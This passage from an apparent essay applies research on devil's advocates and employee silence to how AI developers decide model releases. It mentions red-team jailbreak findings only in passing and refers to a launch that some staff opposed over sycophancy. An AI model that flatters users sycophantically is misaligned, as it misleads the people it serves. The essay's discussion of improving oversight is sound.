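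However, Nemeth and colleagues measured the number and quality of ideas, and a release decision needs the right answer more than many ideas. Experiments that measured decisions have found more benefit from a devil's advocate. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with one made better decisions than groups that only talked, though they also had more personal conflict. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), three-person groups repeatedly decided how to divide money between two options. They were less inclined to persist with a losing choice when members had started with different views and also used a devil's advocate. An appointed critic seems useful, but probably works best where some real disagreement already exists.

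When a red teamer shows that a jailbreak works, it doesn't matter whether they think the model is dangerous, even though a red team may look like a group of professional devil's advocates. The experiments apply more to the later argument over what the jailbreak means. There, an employee assigned to criticise the safety report, as one internal team was for Claude Opus 4, may be easier to dismiss than a colleague who actually thinks the launch is a mistake. A developer that wants real dissent would do better to find out who already has doubts and invite them.

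### Silence towards superiors

People do not always voice their doubts. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees, and most could remember keeping a concern from a superior. Their most common reason was fear that others would see them negatively, for example as troublemakers, and that this would damage relationships they valued.

This was an interview study, not an experiment, so it cannot show how often silence leads to a bad decision. Staff at AI companies may also be more willing to speak up than most, because their skills are scarce and they can find other work. But staff at OpenAI have presumably noticed the dismissal of three colleagues over alleged leaks to METR.

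Even so, a leader who asks a full room whether anyone objects should not read much into silence. NASA's managers made that mistake before the Challenger launch. Asking every tester to write down, before the meeting, whether they would go ahead and why would be more informative. The decision-maker should then get those answers unedited. If OpenAI had done this with HH, the decision-maker would have known how many people on the Model Behavior team opposed the launch, and would have read the word "sycophancy" if any of them had used it.
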